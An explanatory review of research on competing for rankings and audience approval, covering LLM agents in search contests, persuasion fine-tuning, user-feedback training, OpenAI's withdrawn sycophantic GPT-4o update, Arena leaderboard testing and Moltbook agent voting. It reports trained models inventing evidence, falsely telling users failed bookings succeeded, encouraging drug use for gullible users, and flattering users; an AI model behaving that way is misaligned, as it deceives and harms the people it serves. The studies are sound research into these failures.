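After seven rounds, the difference between students and Llama agents was small. About one in 20 of the students' texts was a duplicate, compared with one in ten for the Llama agents that saw full rankings. Even when they weren't exact copies, the AI agents' texts were more alike than the students'. The students may have had an extra reason not to copy, because earlier contests of this kind penalised copying. Raifer's contest, for instance, automatically ranked exact copies last.

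Mordo and colleagues conclude that AI agents tend to mimic the winner even more than people do. But all the AI agents in a contest used the same model and the same type of prompt, and differed only in their assigned persona, such as a student, an editor or an English teacher. They also had instructions to stay close to their starting text. Several copies of one model with the same starting text could produce similar documents even if none of them imitated the winner. The researchers could have separated the two causes by showing some agents a randomly shuffled ranking. Any similarity that remained would have come from the shared model, instructions and starting text.

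The distribution of wins also suggests that the AI agents were nearly interchangeable. The most successful student in each group won 2.62 times as many rounds as an average competitor, while the most successful AI agent won 1.4 times as many. If every round were a lottery between four players, the luckiest would win about 1.8 times the average over the students' seven rounds and about 1.4 times the average over the agents' 30. The agents' figure is therefore almost exactly what chance would produce, while the students' is well above it.

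The choice of model had the largest effect on how similar the documents became, followed by the prompt, although the main comparison covered only two models. Gemma agents copied much more than Llama agents. Llama agents copied more when their prompt showed full rankings, including the winning text, than when it showed randomly chosen pairs.

Llama agents converged to about the same degree whether the ranking function matched keywords or compared the text's meaning with the query's. The choice of function may still matter, because Mordo and colleagues measured how similar the texts were, not what they had in common. Any ranking gives authors a winner to copy, so different functions could produce equal amounts of copying but very different texts. The planted texts about Barbados are evidence that whatever ranks first strongly influences what authors write.

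In one variant, the researchers told Llama agents not to copy other players. These agents produced more distinct texts, but in most rounds raters scored their top-ranked documents lower for quality and relevance than those of agents without the instruction. Mordo and colleagues suggest that the ban stopped agents from learning from good documents. The difference was small, and the raters often disagreed with each other. If the difference is real, copying helps searchers somewhat by spreading good answers, though it also makes the results repetitive.

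### Agents trained to win

Those agents learned about the ranking function only from the rankings in their prompts. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) later used rankings to train the models themselves. They simulated contests on 450 queries and took the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked texts from one round of each. They adjusted the model to make texts like the winner more likely and texts like the loser less likely. Each trained agent then competed on 50 new queries against four untrained agents, so it would have won 20% of rounds by chance.

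| Trained model | Rounds won against its own untrained model | Rounds won against a mix of models |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 75% | 60% |
| Llama | 59% | 24% |
| Gemma | 54% | 34% |
| Qwen | 49% | 33% |

Mistral was the weakest of the four models before training. Training against rivals seems to have mattered a great deal. When Mistral trained on rankings of its own variants of a text instead, it won only 29% of rounds against the mix of models.

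A trained agent can also do well under a ranking function it wasn't trained with. After training with the Contriever ranking function, Mistral won 50% of rounds under another function, E5, and 58% under a keyword-based one. But an agent trained with E5 won less than 30% of rounds under each of the other functions. Practising with a free ranking function might therefore help authors a lot or very little on a real search engine, depending on which function they choose.

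Agents that won more often did not always write more relevant pages. In the first round against the mix of models, raters gave the trained Mistral agent an average relevance score of 2.73 out of 3, compared with 1.83 for an untrained one. By round 30 the scores were almost equal, at 2.80 and 2.77, but the trained agent won 66% of rounds at that stage and the untrained one 6%. The ranking function favoured something that the raters' scores did not capture, though a three-point scale may hide real differences between good pages.

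The agents also changed what the original texts said. A separate one-round test measured how well the original text supported each edited version's sentences. Students' edits scored 0.79, the trained Mistral agent's 0.41 and the untrained one's 0.35. Three larger untrained models scored between 0.67 and 0.94, so this may be mostly a weakness of small models. A seller might accept unsupported claims about a product if the rewritten page ranked higher, but a customer would object to them.

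The advantage also depends on how many authors use the method. In five-player contests where every agent used Mistral, a single trained agent won between 60% and 75% of rounds, depending on the randomness setting used for the model's writing. If all five are trained, each wins 20% on average, the same as before anyone trained. Every author still has a reason to train, because an untrained author does badly against trained rivals.

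When Mordo and colleagues increased the number of trained agents from one to five, the documents became more similar and their scores from the ranking function did not change significantly, so the competing authors as a group gained nothing in rank. Searchers might get more relevant pages in the early rounds, but they would have fewer distinct pages to choose from.

### Writing for AI readers

Many search engines now use language models to rank pages. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) cites research which found that such systems favour text written by language models. An author could then move up by having a model rephrase a page, without adding anything useful. People who write without a model but imitate the top results would also pick up the models' style.

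Part of this preference may reflect real differences in quality. In the simulator study, raters scored the AI agents' top-ranked documents between 2.3 and 2.7 out of 3 for quality, and the students' documents about 2.1. To measure the bias alone, researchers need pairs of texts that contain the same information and that people consider equally good.

Nachimovsky and colleagues also ran their own experiments, in which AI agents edited documents to improve the documents' rank. The agents were more successful when they used the same language model as the ranking system. This gives authors a reason to find out which model a search engine uses and to write with it. If many authors did this, their pages would become more alike even if they never read each other's pages.

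AI search engines add a step after retrieval, in which a language model writes an answer that cites some of the retrieved pages. Authors who practise *generative engine optimisation* edit their pages to appear in these answers. Their pages still have to do well in retrieval, where the ranking contests apply most directly, but the answer may not cite the highest-ranked pages.

An answer can cite several pages, so more than one author can win. But if the number of citations per answer stays the same, a tactic that doubles one page's chance of being cited cannot double every page's chance. Researchers could measure how much of the gain would last once competitors used the tactic too by applying it to one page per query, then to all the competing pages, and counting the citations each time. They would also need to check whether the answers became more accurate, since a tactic such as adding reliable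 sources could help readers even after it stopped giving any author an advantage.

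## Training language models on audience approval

The search contests used a ranking function to choose the winners. Developers can also train a language model on an audience's reactions, such as purchases, votes, likes or thumbs-up ratings. The model then gets better at producing whatever the audience rewards, which may include false claims.

### Messages that compete for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Moloch was a god said to have demanded child sacrifice. A Language Log post of the same name traces their use of the name to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

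Every message was based on a real text. The pitches were for electronic goods sold on Amazon, the campaign statements used biographies of congressional candidates, and the posts summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. El and Zou used 1,024 texts of each kind for training and another 1,024 for testing. They prompted the models to write a persuasive message that stayed faithful to the source.

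For each training text, the model wrote two messages, reasoning before each one. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then played 20 readers, including film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each reader commented on both messages and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like.

El and Zou used these choices to *fine-tune* the model, which means training an existing model further. Their simpler method, *rejection fine-tuning*, discards the losing message and minimises

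loss = −E[log π(m* | a)]

Here a is the source text, m* is the majority's preferred message together with the reasoning behind it, and π(m* | a) is the probability that the model writes m* given a. E is the average over all the training texts. The loss falls as the preferred messages become more probable. The losing message does not appear in the formula, so the model never learns what was wrong with it.

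The other method, *text feedback*, also trains the model to predict the audience's comments:

loss = −E[log π(m* | a)] − λ·E[log π(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log π(t₂₀ | a, m₁, m₂)]

The two messages are m₁ and m₂, the 20 comments are t₁ to t₂₀, and λ is the weight given to the comments, which El and Zou set to 1. A comment may point out a weak sentence in a winning pitch, which a vote cannot do.

El and Zou applied both methods to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version for the approval of the simulated audience. The table shows how far each trained model's win rate exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

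| Model and method | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winners only | +0.1 | +2.4 | +5.4 |
| Qwen, winners and comments | +0.5 | +3.0 | +7.5 |
| Llama, winners only | +6.3 | +4.2 | +2.8 |
| Llama, winners and comments | +5.9 | +4.9 | +2.4 |

GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked the test messages for five kinds of harm. The next table shows the percentage of messages it flagged, averaged over three checks.

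| Harm | Qwen untrained | Qwen, winners only | Qwen, winners and comments | Llama untrained | Llama, winners only | Llama, winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
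| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The rate rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons with an untrained model. Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts. These posts received more likes after training, even though disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback. Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but was still below Llama's.

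The abstract, which El and Zou kept for the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, pairs gains and harms from different runs in its election and sales figures. Only the social media figures all come from one run. For elections, the abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. The gain comes from a Llama run, but both increases in harm come from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 points. For sales, the 6.3% gain comes from Llama trained on winners only, which increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14% increase in misrepresentation reported in the abstract comes from Llama trained with comments.

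Relative increases can also make small changes look large. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation was from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. Its sales hardly changed in that run, so the result is not an example of a trade-off between honesty and sales.

### How far the results go

The judge defined disinformation narrowly, as any number that was not in the source, so a false statement without a number would not count. One flagged post gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta as 80, when the article's figure was at least 78. For populism, the judge looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which can express a sincere opinion. Misrepresentation is closer to ordinary dishonesty. For example, after training with comments, a model described a case for a Garmin watch as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

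El and Zou compared the judge's decisions with human labels on 20 messages for each harm. The decisions mostly matched the labels, but the judge missed four of the ten messages that people considered unsafe encouragement.

The choice of audience also affected the results. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, and on average misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. On social media, disinformation rose in only one of the four runs.

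Real people liked the trained sales pitches about as much as the simulated customers did. In 925 comparisons, 38 participants preferred the pitch from Llama trained with comments 520 times, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% in the simulation. The reported p-value of 0.00016 understates the uncertainty because it was calculated as if every answer were independent, although each person gave about 24 answers and everyone in a group judged the same products. El and Zou asked only which description made people more likely to buy, so the test cannot show whether false claims helped. They acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims. A customer can, for example, return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone.

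It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the audience's choices. Before training, 1.66% of Qwen's social media posts contained an invented number. Even if the audience had always preferred such posts, at most about 3.3% of the winners would have contained one, because each winner was chosen from only two candidates. Qwen trained with comments reached 4.79%, so fine-tuning probably changed something more general, such as how closely the model follows its source.

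Selection more easily explains the rise in populism. About 27% of Qwen's campaign statements were populist before training. Training on the winners would raise this share to 30% if the two statements for each candidate varied independently and voters chose the populist one about 58% of the time when only one was populist. El and Zou could have separated the effects of selection and fine-tuning by also training a model on a randomly chosen message from each pair. Any increase in harm in that model would have come from fine-tuning alone.

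The experiment did not include rivals adapting to one another. The same model wrote both messages in each training pair, trained once, and then competed with its earlier self. Real sellers could copy each other's pitches and retrain many times. If they all trained equally well, none would gain an advantage, as in the search contests, and they might all be less honest. El and Zou warn of this race to the bottom, but the experiment was too short to produce one.

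There is little evidence about larger models. El and Zou also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial service and saw gains of 6 to 8 points in sales but almost none on social media. The service rejected the election fine-tuning job as unsafe.

### Direct rewards for persuasion

In the closest later test, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a model was rewarded directly for changing a listener's mind. The test used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and a larger one played a juror, who gave a probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was mainly the change in that probability. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify.

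Before training, the smallest prosecutor model raised a sceptical juror's chance of convicting from 10% to an average of 59%. After 100 training steps, it raised that chance to 96%, and its invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. In one case, the defendant was accused of murdering a man who had worn white during a ghost scare. A model claimed, without support from the evidence, that nobody had reported seeing a ghost that night.

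The model invented evidence more often when the juror was harder to persuade. It did so in 73% of trials when trained against a juror who started at 50%, and in nearly all trials when trained against the sceptical juror. The trials had no defence lawyer, so pressure to persuade an audience can increase dishonesty even without a competitor.

Wei and colleagues also examined which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with the largest changes in the juror's belief. Misrepresentation, false evidence and pressuring the juror to change their mind ranked near the top, as did logical arguments. Honest persuasion could therefore also earn a high reward, but the reward did not favour it over lying.

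Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. As training went on, the models got worse at recognising invented claims when Wei and colleagues asked them whether the claims were true. A single AI model both acted as the juror and checked for fabrication, so consistent errors in its judgement could have affected both the reward and the count of fabrications.

Instructions did little to prevent the problem. When prompts defined acceptable and unacceptable strategies, the two prosecutor models used 6% and 14% fewer unacceptable strategies before training, but they soon returned to them once training rewarded persuasion. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes identified a strategy as forbidden just before using it. Adding a penalty for unacceptable strategies to the reward cut their use by more than half, though the models did not become as persuasive as they did without it.

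### Thumbs-up from users

Chatbot developers can collect approval ratings from their users for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, who rated the latest version each round. In one task, users asked for help with a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of booking by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

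In another task, users described problems such as drug use, and some of them gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else normal advice. A developer who looked only at average approval would see a slight improvement, because the 2% gave higher ratings. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

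Williams and colleagues designed these users to reward bad advice, and put hints that they were gullible in the background information the model read. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on approval can learn to find and exploit such users, but not how common they are. A real chatbot would have to identify them from the conversation or its memory of earlier ones.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

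In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*.

User approval influenced the update both during training and when OpenAI decided whether to release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In a later A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically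 for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for an investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. It describes how engineers made many versions of the update and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled it because of the test results.

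An A/B test of this kind selects among whole models, while training selects among individual answers. If users enjoy flattery and some candidate versions flatter more than others, a more flattering version will do better in the test, even if the developer never trained on thumbs-up ratings.

OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The update had also changed ChatGPT's memory and added newer data, so OpenAI would have to compare two versions that differed only in the thumbs-up reward to find out how much the reward contributed.

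In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But users also returned to HH more often, so a long-term measure based on return visits might have favoured it too.

The Times investigation also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. The count covers ChatGPT in general, not just the withdrawn update, and individual cases cannot show how many of these crises would have happened anyway.

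### Public votes on models

Public leaderboards let an audience compare models from different companies. Visitors to Arena enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison wrote that Arena's scores now influenced how people judged billions of dollars of investment.

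Arena calculates the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

On this scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons, and an 11-point lead means winning 51.6%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies were testing unreleased versions of their models under anonymous names and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard.

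Part of the advantage from such testing is luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. With margins of about 20 points, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that publishes only its best score benefits from these random differences. With the same margins, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high.

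Singh and colleagues also simulated companies whose versions differed. In one passage they put the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions, and in another at about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would disappear as new votes came in.

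New votes remove only the part of the gain that came from luck. If voters really prefer one of the 27 versions, it will keep its lead after release. Arena considers this a benefit because its votes help companies find their best models. That is true only if voters prefer better models, but ChatGPT's users preferred HH. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive typical users find answers, rather than how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. It relies largely on Singh and colleagues' findings and adds no new measurements.

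Companies can also train on the conversations their models have on Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. The researchers also ran an experiment with a fixed training budget, in which they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena responded that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to handle Arena-style prompts, but it doesn't measure how many places the model would gain on the live leaderboard.

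Meta submitted to the leaderboard an "experimental" version of Llama 4 customised for human preference, rather than the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version and updated their rules.

The operators have since tightened the rules on private testing. Under the earlier rules, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a score was provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Under the rules Arena published in April 2026, the score of any model it tested anonymously before release stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score for a model before its general release must confirm in writing that it will release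 the same model.

These changes deal with lucky scores and with substitutions like Meta's. Companies can still test several versions, see the results privately and release the one that voters like best. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting the number of versions, for example to three at a time.

Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Since September 2025, Arena has sold AI developers detailed analyses of their models based on users' feedback, so developers can pay to learn what voters like.

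Arena's newest ranking covers alignment, including whether models take actions nobody requested or falsely claim to have finished a task. Users can easily miss such false claims, as the simulated customers did when the chatbot lied about their bookings.

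## Votes, karma and copied posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Arena's voters are people, but on Moltbook AI agents vote on each other's posts. The site opened in late January 2026 and works like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called *submolts*, where they also comment on posts and vote them up or down. An agent's *karma* measures the approval its posts and comments have received over time. The feed can rank posts by their votes.

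The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works in the background on its owner's computer. OpenClaw can load *skills*, which are files of instructions for particular jobs, and it has a *heartbeat*, a timer that runs a checklist every 30 minutes by default. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Moltbook uses both. The owner installs the Moltbook skill, which instructs the agent to add a step to its heartbeat. The agent then regularly downloads a second file from Moltbook's server and follows its instructions to check the feed and perhaps comment or write a post. Moltbook's operators can therefore change every agent's routine by editing this one file.

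### The people behind the agents

A reader cannot tell from a post whether an agent wrote it unprompted. Owners write their agents' instructions, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that anyone with an API key, a code that lets software use the site, could post as any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, looked into several of the most widely shared Moltbook screenshots and either traced them to human marketing accounts or found that the posts did not exist on the site.

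Estimates conflict on how many people were behind the agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Only about 12% of the registered agents ever posted or commented. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, almost all with just one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms.

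Agents verified through different X accounts may still belong to the same person, because owners verify an agent with a post on X and one person can open many accounts there. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 71% of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description, and that the median account had no followers. It also found an identical post about a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times under 136 agent names, and that the agents that posted most about cryptocurrency belonged to coordinated groups.

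Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026 (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). The deal brought the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, into Meta's AI division. A Meta spokesperson praised the idea of connecting agents through an "always-on directory" (The Next Web, *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*).

In October, agents still wrote about 10,000 posts a day on the site. But only a few dozen new agents became active each day, and the number of agents active each week had fallen by more than 90% from a peak of about 124,000. Activity had already dropped sharply within weeks of the launch, so the sale was not the main cause of the decline.

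### Who received the votes

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, analysed 20,040 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every account has the same amount and close to 1 if one account has almost everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of all upvotes.

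Some of these votes look suspicious. One post had 886,840 upvotes, almost five times the number of agents that posted or commented on Moltbook in its first eight months. If the count is right, most of the votes came from accounts that only voted or that voted repeatedly. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' collection of 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days, no post had more than 7,858 upvotes. When Price and colleagues left out the 16 accounts with the most upvotes, the Gini coefficient fell to 0.837. This figure is probably a better guide to how agents normally distributed attention, which was still much more unequal than posting.

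The first quarter of agents to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 1.9 for the last quarter. The medians were 21 and 1. Cumulative advantage could explain this gap, but the early agents also had more days to collect votes and fewer competitors.

De Marzo and colleagues studied more than four million posts from Moltbook's first eight months and found several patterns familiar from human platforms. A few posts attracted very long discussions, while most attracted little or none. Interest faded at a similar rate to Twitter, and a ten-hour-old post gained comments roughly a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. Spam distorted the raw numbers, so the researchers removed 33,578 posts that bots had flooded with comments. These posts held about half of all the comments collected.

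On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, it has only about six times as many, because upvotes grow in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power 0.79. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether downvotes, the author's standing, the timing of votes or heated arguments could explain the difference, and none did. A general reluctance to upvote wouldn't explain it either, because it would reduce votes on small and large discussions by the same proportion.

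### Whether agents respond to upvotes

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, argue that agents respond strongly to social rewards. They followed 148,000 agents from the launch to 28 February 2026. For each agent with an upvoted post, they found the post with the highest score and calculated

share after the peak = posts written after the peak ÷ all posts

They interpret a share above 50% as a sign that the reward made the agent post more. The average share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and fell steadily to about 35% for agents with around 5 karma. Below that, it fluctuated too much to interpret.

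If votes had no effect and an agent's best post were equally likely to be any of its n posts, an average of (n − 1)/2 posts would come after it by chance. The expected share of posts after the best one would therefore be (n − 1)/(2n).

| Posts by the agent | Expected share after the peak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 100 | 49.5% |

The expected share of posts that come after the peak is always below 50%, because the peak post itself counts only towards the total. Chance would give an agent with three or four posts a share of about 35%, and that number of posts is typical, since the median agent posted three times (Ayan, 2026, *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*). If agents with more karma also posted more, their share would rise towards 50% even if no agent reacted to votes.

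Timing might explain the remaining ten percentage points, which chance cannot. Attention was easier to get in Moltbook's first days, so an agent's most popular post would tend to be an early one. The share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32% after 5 February, as the number of posts grew. If an agent posts once a day for 30 days and its most popular post is on day 6, 80% of its posts come after the peak, even though its pace never changed. Ties can have the same effect if researchers count the earliest of several equally popular posts as the peak.

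Feng and colleagues could remove the effect of the number of posts by shuffling each agent's scores among its posts and recalculating the share. To account for timing, they would need to compare the change in each agent's posting rate after its peak with the change over the same days among similar agents whose posts scored lower. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) estimated what human Reddit users would have done without their upvotes, and found that highly upvoted users went on to write posts that received more positive feedback than they would have otherwise.

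In MoltNet, Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with the *persona* in each agent's profile, a short description of its character or interests. Among 9,214 agents, the average similarity fell from 0.345 before their most upvoted post to 0.256 after it, with 71% of the agents showing a decline.

But agents drift from their personas over time anyway. In another MoltNet test, which did not involve votes, the average similarity of posts and comments to the agent's persona fell from 0.509 to 0.476 during an agent's first week. New agents often begin by introducing themselves, in posts that naturally resemble their profiles. Comparing posts before and after almost any date could therefore show some drift.

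*The Moltbook Files* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that agents shift their content "toward upvoted patterns", but MoltNet's persona test did not measure this. An agent can move away from its persona without moving towards content that wins votes. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents largely ignored feedback and the agents they interacted with. The average content of a day's posts soon stabilised, but individual posts remained varied.

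*Form Without Function* argues that Moltbook's votes provide no information. A post's upvotes barely correlated with its length (0.06) or with whether it contained a link (0.02). Of 6.7 million comments, 97.3% received no upvotes. The agent with the most karma had written only four posts.

Length and links are poor measures of quality, so these correlations do not show that agents voted at random. In De Marzo and colleagues' data, upvotes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the author's karma, but karma comes from votes, so the correlation is partly circular.

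Agents could also learn from votes that are unrelated to quality. In the search contests, students imitated texts that researchers had ranked first regardless of merit. So in principle, both readings of Moltbook could be true.

Most agents probably never saw the results of votes on their posts, which is a better reason to doubt that they learned from votes. The heartbeat file had no step for checking replies to an agent's own posts until about 1 March, after MoltNet's data end. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91% of authors never commented in their own threads. Some owners may, however, have told their agents to track their scores.

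### The mbc-20 episode

Popular formats came and went quickly on Moltbook. Price and colleagues found religious language in 14% of posts on 29 January, much of it about "Crustafarianism", a religion invented in the agents' posts. By 8 February the share had fallen below 4%. Language about coding competitions peaked on 4 February and language about cryptocurrency on 6 February. The researchers suggest that different templates won attention at different stages, but they measured how common each theme was, not how many votes it received.

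The most common template was mbc-20, which accounted for 57.2% of all posts in MoltNet's data. Developers outside Moltbook had adapted it from BRC-20, a format for creating tokens on Bitcoin. A typical post was one line of code with the protocol's name, the operation "mint", a token such as CLAW and an amount such as 100. A separate website read these posts and credited the tokens to the agents that posted them. Owners who linked a cryptocurrency wallet could then claim the tokens on a blockchain.

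Minting was already common by 8 February, when it accounted for three of the ten largest topics in Price and colleagues' sample. The next day, agents published 356,389 mbc-20 posts, which made up 96% of that day's posts and about 60% of all mbc-20 posts in MoltNet's data. According to Ayan, 73,750 agents posted for the first time that day.

Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about the protocol in submolts devoted to other subjects, and 305 of them were complaints from other agents. One agent wrote that its feed was "90% JSON blobs", referring to the data format of the minting posts. Feng and colleagues describe the complaints as agents enforcing their communities' norms, but they do not show that any minting agent stopped because of a complaint.

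On 14 February, Moltbook told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its main community, m/general. By March, agents were publishing about as many ordinary posts as token posts each day. Ayan classed 62.8% of posts from the first 61 days as token transactions, a slightly broader category that includes commands for launching new tokens.

The tokens are a more likely reason for the surge than upvotes. An agent earned tokens for each valid post, whether or not anyone read it. In *Agents in the Wild*, posts about cryptocurrency had an average score of 34, compared with 96 for other posts, so a feed ranked by votes would have tended to push them down.

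Moltbook's shared instructions are also an unlikely cause, because the site's operators did not create the protocol and soon discouraged it. The private instructions owners gave their agents probably mattered more. Ayan attributes the rapid spread to owners who set up their agents to take part.

The accounts themselves support this explanation. The table shows how many agents wrote each kind of post in Ayan's data.

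| Kind of posts written | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only token transactions | 109,959 | 63.7% |
| Only ordinary posts | 56,417 | 32.7% |
| Both | 6,362 | 3.7% |

Among the agents that wrote both ordinary and minting posts and had usable dates, 2,580 began with ordinary posts. They were only about 4% of the agents that ever wrote an ordinary post. If the template had spread mainly because agents saw it in their feeds and imitated it, many more should have switched to minting. Most of the growth came from owners adding accounts that only minted. The owners may have copied each other, but this would not be visible in posts on Moltbook.

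It is unclear how many people ran the minting agents. At Wiz's average of 88 agents per person, about 840 people could have controlled all the agents that first posted on 9 February, but that average includes inactive accounts and may not apply to the minters. *Agents in the Wild* found coordinated groups, which show that some people ran many minting accounts. However, it found the term for CLAW minting only 28,639 times, far too few to cover the surge. Researchers would need Moltbook's registration and login records to count the people responsible.

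The wording is probably identical because a program had to read each post, and one in a different format would presumably have earned nothing. Even thousands of owners who had never seen each other's posts would have had to use the same template.

If one owner runs the same script on several agents, their similar posts can look like a community's custom. Feng and colleagues found at least one group of posts with a consistent format in 130 of 189 larger submolts (Moltbook's communities), and they interpret these formats as shared norms. They would need to know which agents had the same owner to rule out shared scripts.

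### Hard limits and soft advice

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to date six changes, then compared the site's activity in the seven days before and after each one. The last change had only four days of data afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
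| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on posts and comments in an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell by 88% |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Maths puzzle before posts become visible, and looser rules on following | Posts rose by 160% |
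| About 1 March | New heartbeat checklist | Posts fell by 48% |

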